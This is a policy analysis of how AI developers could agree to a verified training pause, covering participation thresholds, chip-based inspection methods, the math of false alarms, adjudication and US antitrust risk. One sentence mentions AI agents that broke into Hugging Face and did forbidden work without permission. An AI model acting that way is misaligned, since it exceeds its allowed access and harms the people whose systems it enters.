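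After an agreement takes effect, growth among outsiders can push the members' share back below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80 percent of computing power, and the members own 80 of the world's 100 units. If outsiders add 15 units, the members' share falls to about 70 percent. A treaty would normally stay in force, but companies would have to write a rule for this into their contract. If they count only once, they stay bound however large the outsiders grow, but if they recount every year, a member that wants to leave can lower the share by selling chips to an outsider. A pause that stopped members from buying chips would also lower their share as outsiders kept buying. The drafters could start the agreement at 80 percent and end it only below 60, so that outsiders would have to grow from 20 units to more than 53 before it ended.

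The parties also have to decide whether a signature is enough to count someone toward the threshold. If it is, the pause starts quickly, but one developer may stop while another signatory is still training. If only verified compliance counts, each may wait for the others to stop first. As a compromise, they could count a signatory once inspectors confirm that it has declared all its chips and installed monitoring equipment. Once the threshold was met, all the members would stop on the same day. Baker and colleagues consider a list of chips less sensitive than a record of their use, which would contain a company's models and algorithms. As a precedent for such declarations, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

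Without a formal signature, people can disagree about whether a company has joined. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers to AI services are suing over a slowdown they say the companies agreed to on September 12. The subscribers count Musk's company as a party, although Musk had promised nothing.

### What inspectors could see

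Baker and colleagues studied how states could check one another's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Inspectors would have to establish whether the chips a member declared did the work it declared, and whether the member left out any chips or uses. The paper, which has not been peer reviewed, describes six largely independent ways to do this.

| Method | Evidence for inspectors | Main weakness |
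|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Signed records of the code and data each chip ran | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that members may not trust |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power use and similar measurements, compared with the declared work | Inspectors probably need separate, trusted computers to rerun some of the work |
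| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie without being caught |
| Intelligence agencies | Human sources, hacking and intercepted messages | Other parties can't easily check the findings |

All six focus on chips because large AI projects need many of them, and the chips are specialized and take up a lot of space. Datasets and algorithms fit on a small drive. Power stations are easy to see, but tracing their electricity to every user can be hard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that inspectors should track chips rather than hope to find secret data centers. Inspectors would still have to define which chips count and deal with developers that spread training over many sites.

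During a pause in training, companies would presumably keep serving customers with their existing models, and one of them could cheat by secretly training on the same chips. One answer is to connect the chips only in small fixed groups, which can run finished models but are impractical for training large ones. Inspectors could then concentrate on the remaining chips. They would still miss small experiments and new ideas, so a developer could spend the pause preparing to move fast when it ended.

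A member that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors catch 95 percent of violations in declared data centers but only 40 percent in hidden ones, a careful cheat will build a hidden one, so the real detection rate is about 40 percent. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade the checks on chips, networks and power until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

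Even clear evidence of a violation may not show who is responsible. The owner of a data center can blame a customer, and a government can blame a company. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring owners and governments to report violations, so that failing to report one would count against them. AI agents, such as those that broke into Hugging Face, make responsibility even harder to assign. An agreement would have to specify whether a developer is in breach when its agents do forbidden work without permission.

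### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose inspectors check each member once a period, perhaps every month. Members break the rules in 5 percent of these member-periods. The inspectors detect 80 percent of breaches, but they also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the member-periods in which the member complied. These rates are only illustrative, because nobody has run such inspections. In 1,000 member-periods, the results would be:

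| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member cheated | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Member complied | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30 percent, are real. If the fear of inspections cut cheating to 1 percent of member-periods, that share would fall to about 7.5 percent. An alarm is therefore less likely to be real when cheating is rarer.

This makes automatic release very fragile. If errors are independent, five members that always comply have a 41 percent chance of at least one false alarm in the first period and a 99.5 percent chance over ten periods. A clause that freed everyone after any alarm would almost certainly end an agreement within ten periods, even if nobody had broken it. Inspectors would have to cut the false alarm rate from one in ten to about one in a thousand to bring the ten-period risk down to 5 percent.

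Automatic release also lets a member leave without breaking the rules or giving notice. The member could set off an alarm at its own data center with unusual but permitted activity, which would release everyone from the commitment.

The members could require further tests before they act. If each test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, about 77 percent of the alarms confirmed by a second test are real, as are 96 percent of those also confirmed by a third. But with three tests, inspectors would confirm only 51 percent of breaches in the period when they occur, compared with 80 percent with one test. The errors may not be independent, because unusual but innocent power use could set off false alarms in two sets of sensors. A second test should therefore use different evidence, such as interviews with staff.

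### Responding to an alarm

Baker and colleagues propose steps that become more burdensome as suspicion grows. The table compares these steps with automatic release, an appeal period and a neutral adjudicator.

| Response | Cost if the member complied | Cost of delay if it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic release | Everyone loses the agreement | None |
| Request for clarification | Some staff time | Cheating continues for days, and the member has a warning |
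| Focused investigation | Expensive extra inspections | Cheating continues until inspectors finish |
| More intrusive checks | Inspectors may see secret code | The member can stall over access |
| Precautionary shutdown of the suspect's chips | Lost revenue | Little at declared sites, but hidden sites keep running |
| Partial penalty | An undeserved loss | A large breach may continue |
| Appeal period before release | Little, because the agreement continues | The others stay bound for the whole period |
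| Neutral adjudicator | Fees, and the risk of a wrong ruling | The others stay bound until the ruling |

Members could use several of these together. A request for clarification would clear up many false alarms with little effort. If doubts remained, the suspect could shut down the chips in question while an adjudicator heard the case, which would give it a reason to cooperate quickly. Shutting down chips after every alarm would be too harsh, since a member that always complied would face a shutdown in one period out of ten.

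How long the other members can safely wait depends on what a cheat could gain in the meantime. In the five-party example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a lasting agreement is worth 70 to each member. Suppose the members can either end the agreement at once, which leaves everyone with 0, or investigate for one round and end it only if the alarm proves real. The alarm has a 30 percent chance of being real, and a cheat would have a 10 percent chance of winning a decisive lead during that round. Investigating is then better unless each of the others would lose more than about 1,700 if the cheat won. If the cheat had a 50 percent chance of winning, that limit would fall to about 340. Members can therefore allow a long appeal early in a race, but perhaps not near the end.

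The single auditor in one version of *Coordinated Pausing* could also rule on alleged breaches, but it might be reluctant to admit that it had wrongly reported one, so it would be safer to have one body inspect and another judge. Baker and colleagues cite arms control research that recommends a permanent commission of experts from the parties, who can deal with misunderstandings promptly. But a commission drawn only from the parties could deadlock, so it would need a neutral member with a deciding vote.

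The adjudicator also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the deadline passes without a ruling. Keeping the agreement in force would let a cheat gain by dragging out the case, while releasing every member would give an excuse to any that wanted to leave. The parties could avoid both problems by releasing only the suspect's direct rivals from part of their obligations until the adjudicator rules.

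### Whether competitors may agree to pause

A pause among companies could also fail if a court found it illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a pause this way, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

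A formal agreement to pause carries the highest antitrust risk. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge. Separate contracts with a single auditor are easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still restrict the others' output. Felstead points out that the commitments, monitoring and penalties that help a pause hold are also evidence that an agreement exists.

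A participation trigger would probably add to that evidence, since it openly makes each signatory's obligation depend on its rivals' consent. The companies might be liable even before the trigger is met, because the Sherman Act covers agreements that nobody has acted on. But customers would struggle to prove they were harmed by a pause that never began.

Safety is the obvious defense to an antitrust claim, and the Supreme Court rejected a similar one in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Court held that the Sherman Act rests on the judgment that competition is good for the public, so an industry can't defend a restraint by claiming that competition is dangerous.

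Felstead thinks AI may be different, because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. A court might therefore be more willing to allow a monitored pause that starts only after a failed test. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, suggests a legally safer alternative to a pause, in which companies invest jointly in safety research but set their own development schedules.

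Even a company that expected to win in court might not sign, because it could face years of litigation, damages of three times the customers' losses, and lawsuits from state attorneys general. Legal doubt also makes it harder to hold members to the pause, because courts generally won't enforce a promise that is itself an illegal restraint of trade. A member that left could answer a breach-of-contract claim by arguing that the contract was void.

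### The subscribers' lawsuit and OpenAI's position

*Buist v. Anthropic*, the subscribers' case, may show how courts see the problem. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents. The plaintiffs use Amodei's call for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down on its own. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

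The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement about speed, and Altman's clearest promise was only to admit outside evaluators. A written agreement to pause once a threshold is met would give future plaintiffs much better evidence than a few public replies.

OpenAI thinks companies can work together on safety without waiting for an exemption. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, cited the airline industry as a precedent in September, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. But OpenAI's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind seem to have been about safety rather than a halt, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* notes. The airline precedent doesn't cover a halt either, because airlines can share reports of faulty parts without agreeing to fly fewer planes.

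### What the government could change

US antitrust officials have offered to discuss safety work but have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust section, said that the administration was considering whether to update its guidance, and that any frontier developer could have a meeting but none had asked for one (Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). By October 7, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin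 Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

The guidance Woodward had in mind dates from 2014 and covers cybersecurity. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the guidance lets companies share technical information about threats, rather than prices, output or strategic plans. Similar guidance for AI could protect a warning about a dangerous capability, but not necessarily an agreement to stop work in response.

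| Government action | What it would change | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| General guidance | Companies would know what the agencies consider lawful, and courts might find it persuasive | Customers and states could still sue |
| A Justice Department review letter | Companies would learn the department's view of one specific plan | Customers and states could still sue |
| An exemption passed by Congress | Companies could do whatever the law listed | Anything outside the list, and foreign law |
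| A law requiring a pause | Companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring | When the duty should start and end, and how to bind foreign developers |

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. That would help members warn one another, but it wouldn't cover an agreement on the pace of AI development. A US exemption would still leave companies exposed to antitrust law abroad. The European Union's antitrust chief sees competition among AI companies as a way to reduce risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

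Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that limit competition. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. That flexibility is a drawback for a company deciding whether to join a long pause, since a new administration could withdraw the guidance halfway through. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a critical commentary, recounts that in December 2024 the outgoing Biden administration withdrew general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

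A legal requirement would solve the problem most completely. Felstead considers it the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon. Congress could still use a participation threshold, for instance by making the requirement take effect once other countries had passed similar laws. The government would then decide whether the threshold had been met, and companies would not have to negotiate with one another.

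### Objections to a verified pause

Some critics doubt that a verified pause is possible, even if it is legal. Goldstein's commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, lists five obstacles, the first four of which come from Anthropic's essay. The council takes no position.

Inspection systems for nuclear weapons took decades to build, so time is short. A short pause could begin with whistleblower programs and interviews, which need much less preparation, but governments would take a considerable risk by relying on them for a long pause.

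The ease of hiding training runs is a strong objection to a ban on all AI research, but a weaker one to a limit on training that uses thousands of chips for months. But as members lowered the limit, inspectors would have to watch many more sites. Baker and colleagues concede that states probably can't prevent a given capability forever. They see verification as a way to gain time to build defenses.

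The system would have to cover every serious developer in the world. States could make this easier by using export controls to keep advanced chips in countries that cooperate. Goldstein adds that a pause would be infeasible without control of the chip supply chain. Because chip production is concentrated in Taiwan, inspectors can start counting at a few factories, but this does not help them find chips that buyers hid before the count began.

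Goldstein adds that he thinks China is unlikely to take part. He writes that its interest in safeguards is largely a way to reduce the American lead. If so, China might welcome a pause that stopped American companies, and the United States would not need to trust China's motives if inspectors could confirm that Chinese developers had stopped too. Gains that China made while complying would be harder to address. Goldstein attributes the American lead mainly to better access to computing power, so a pause that let China keep adding chips could erase that lead without any breach for inspectors to find.
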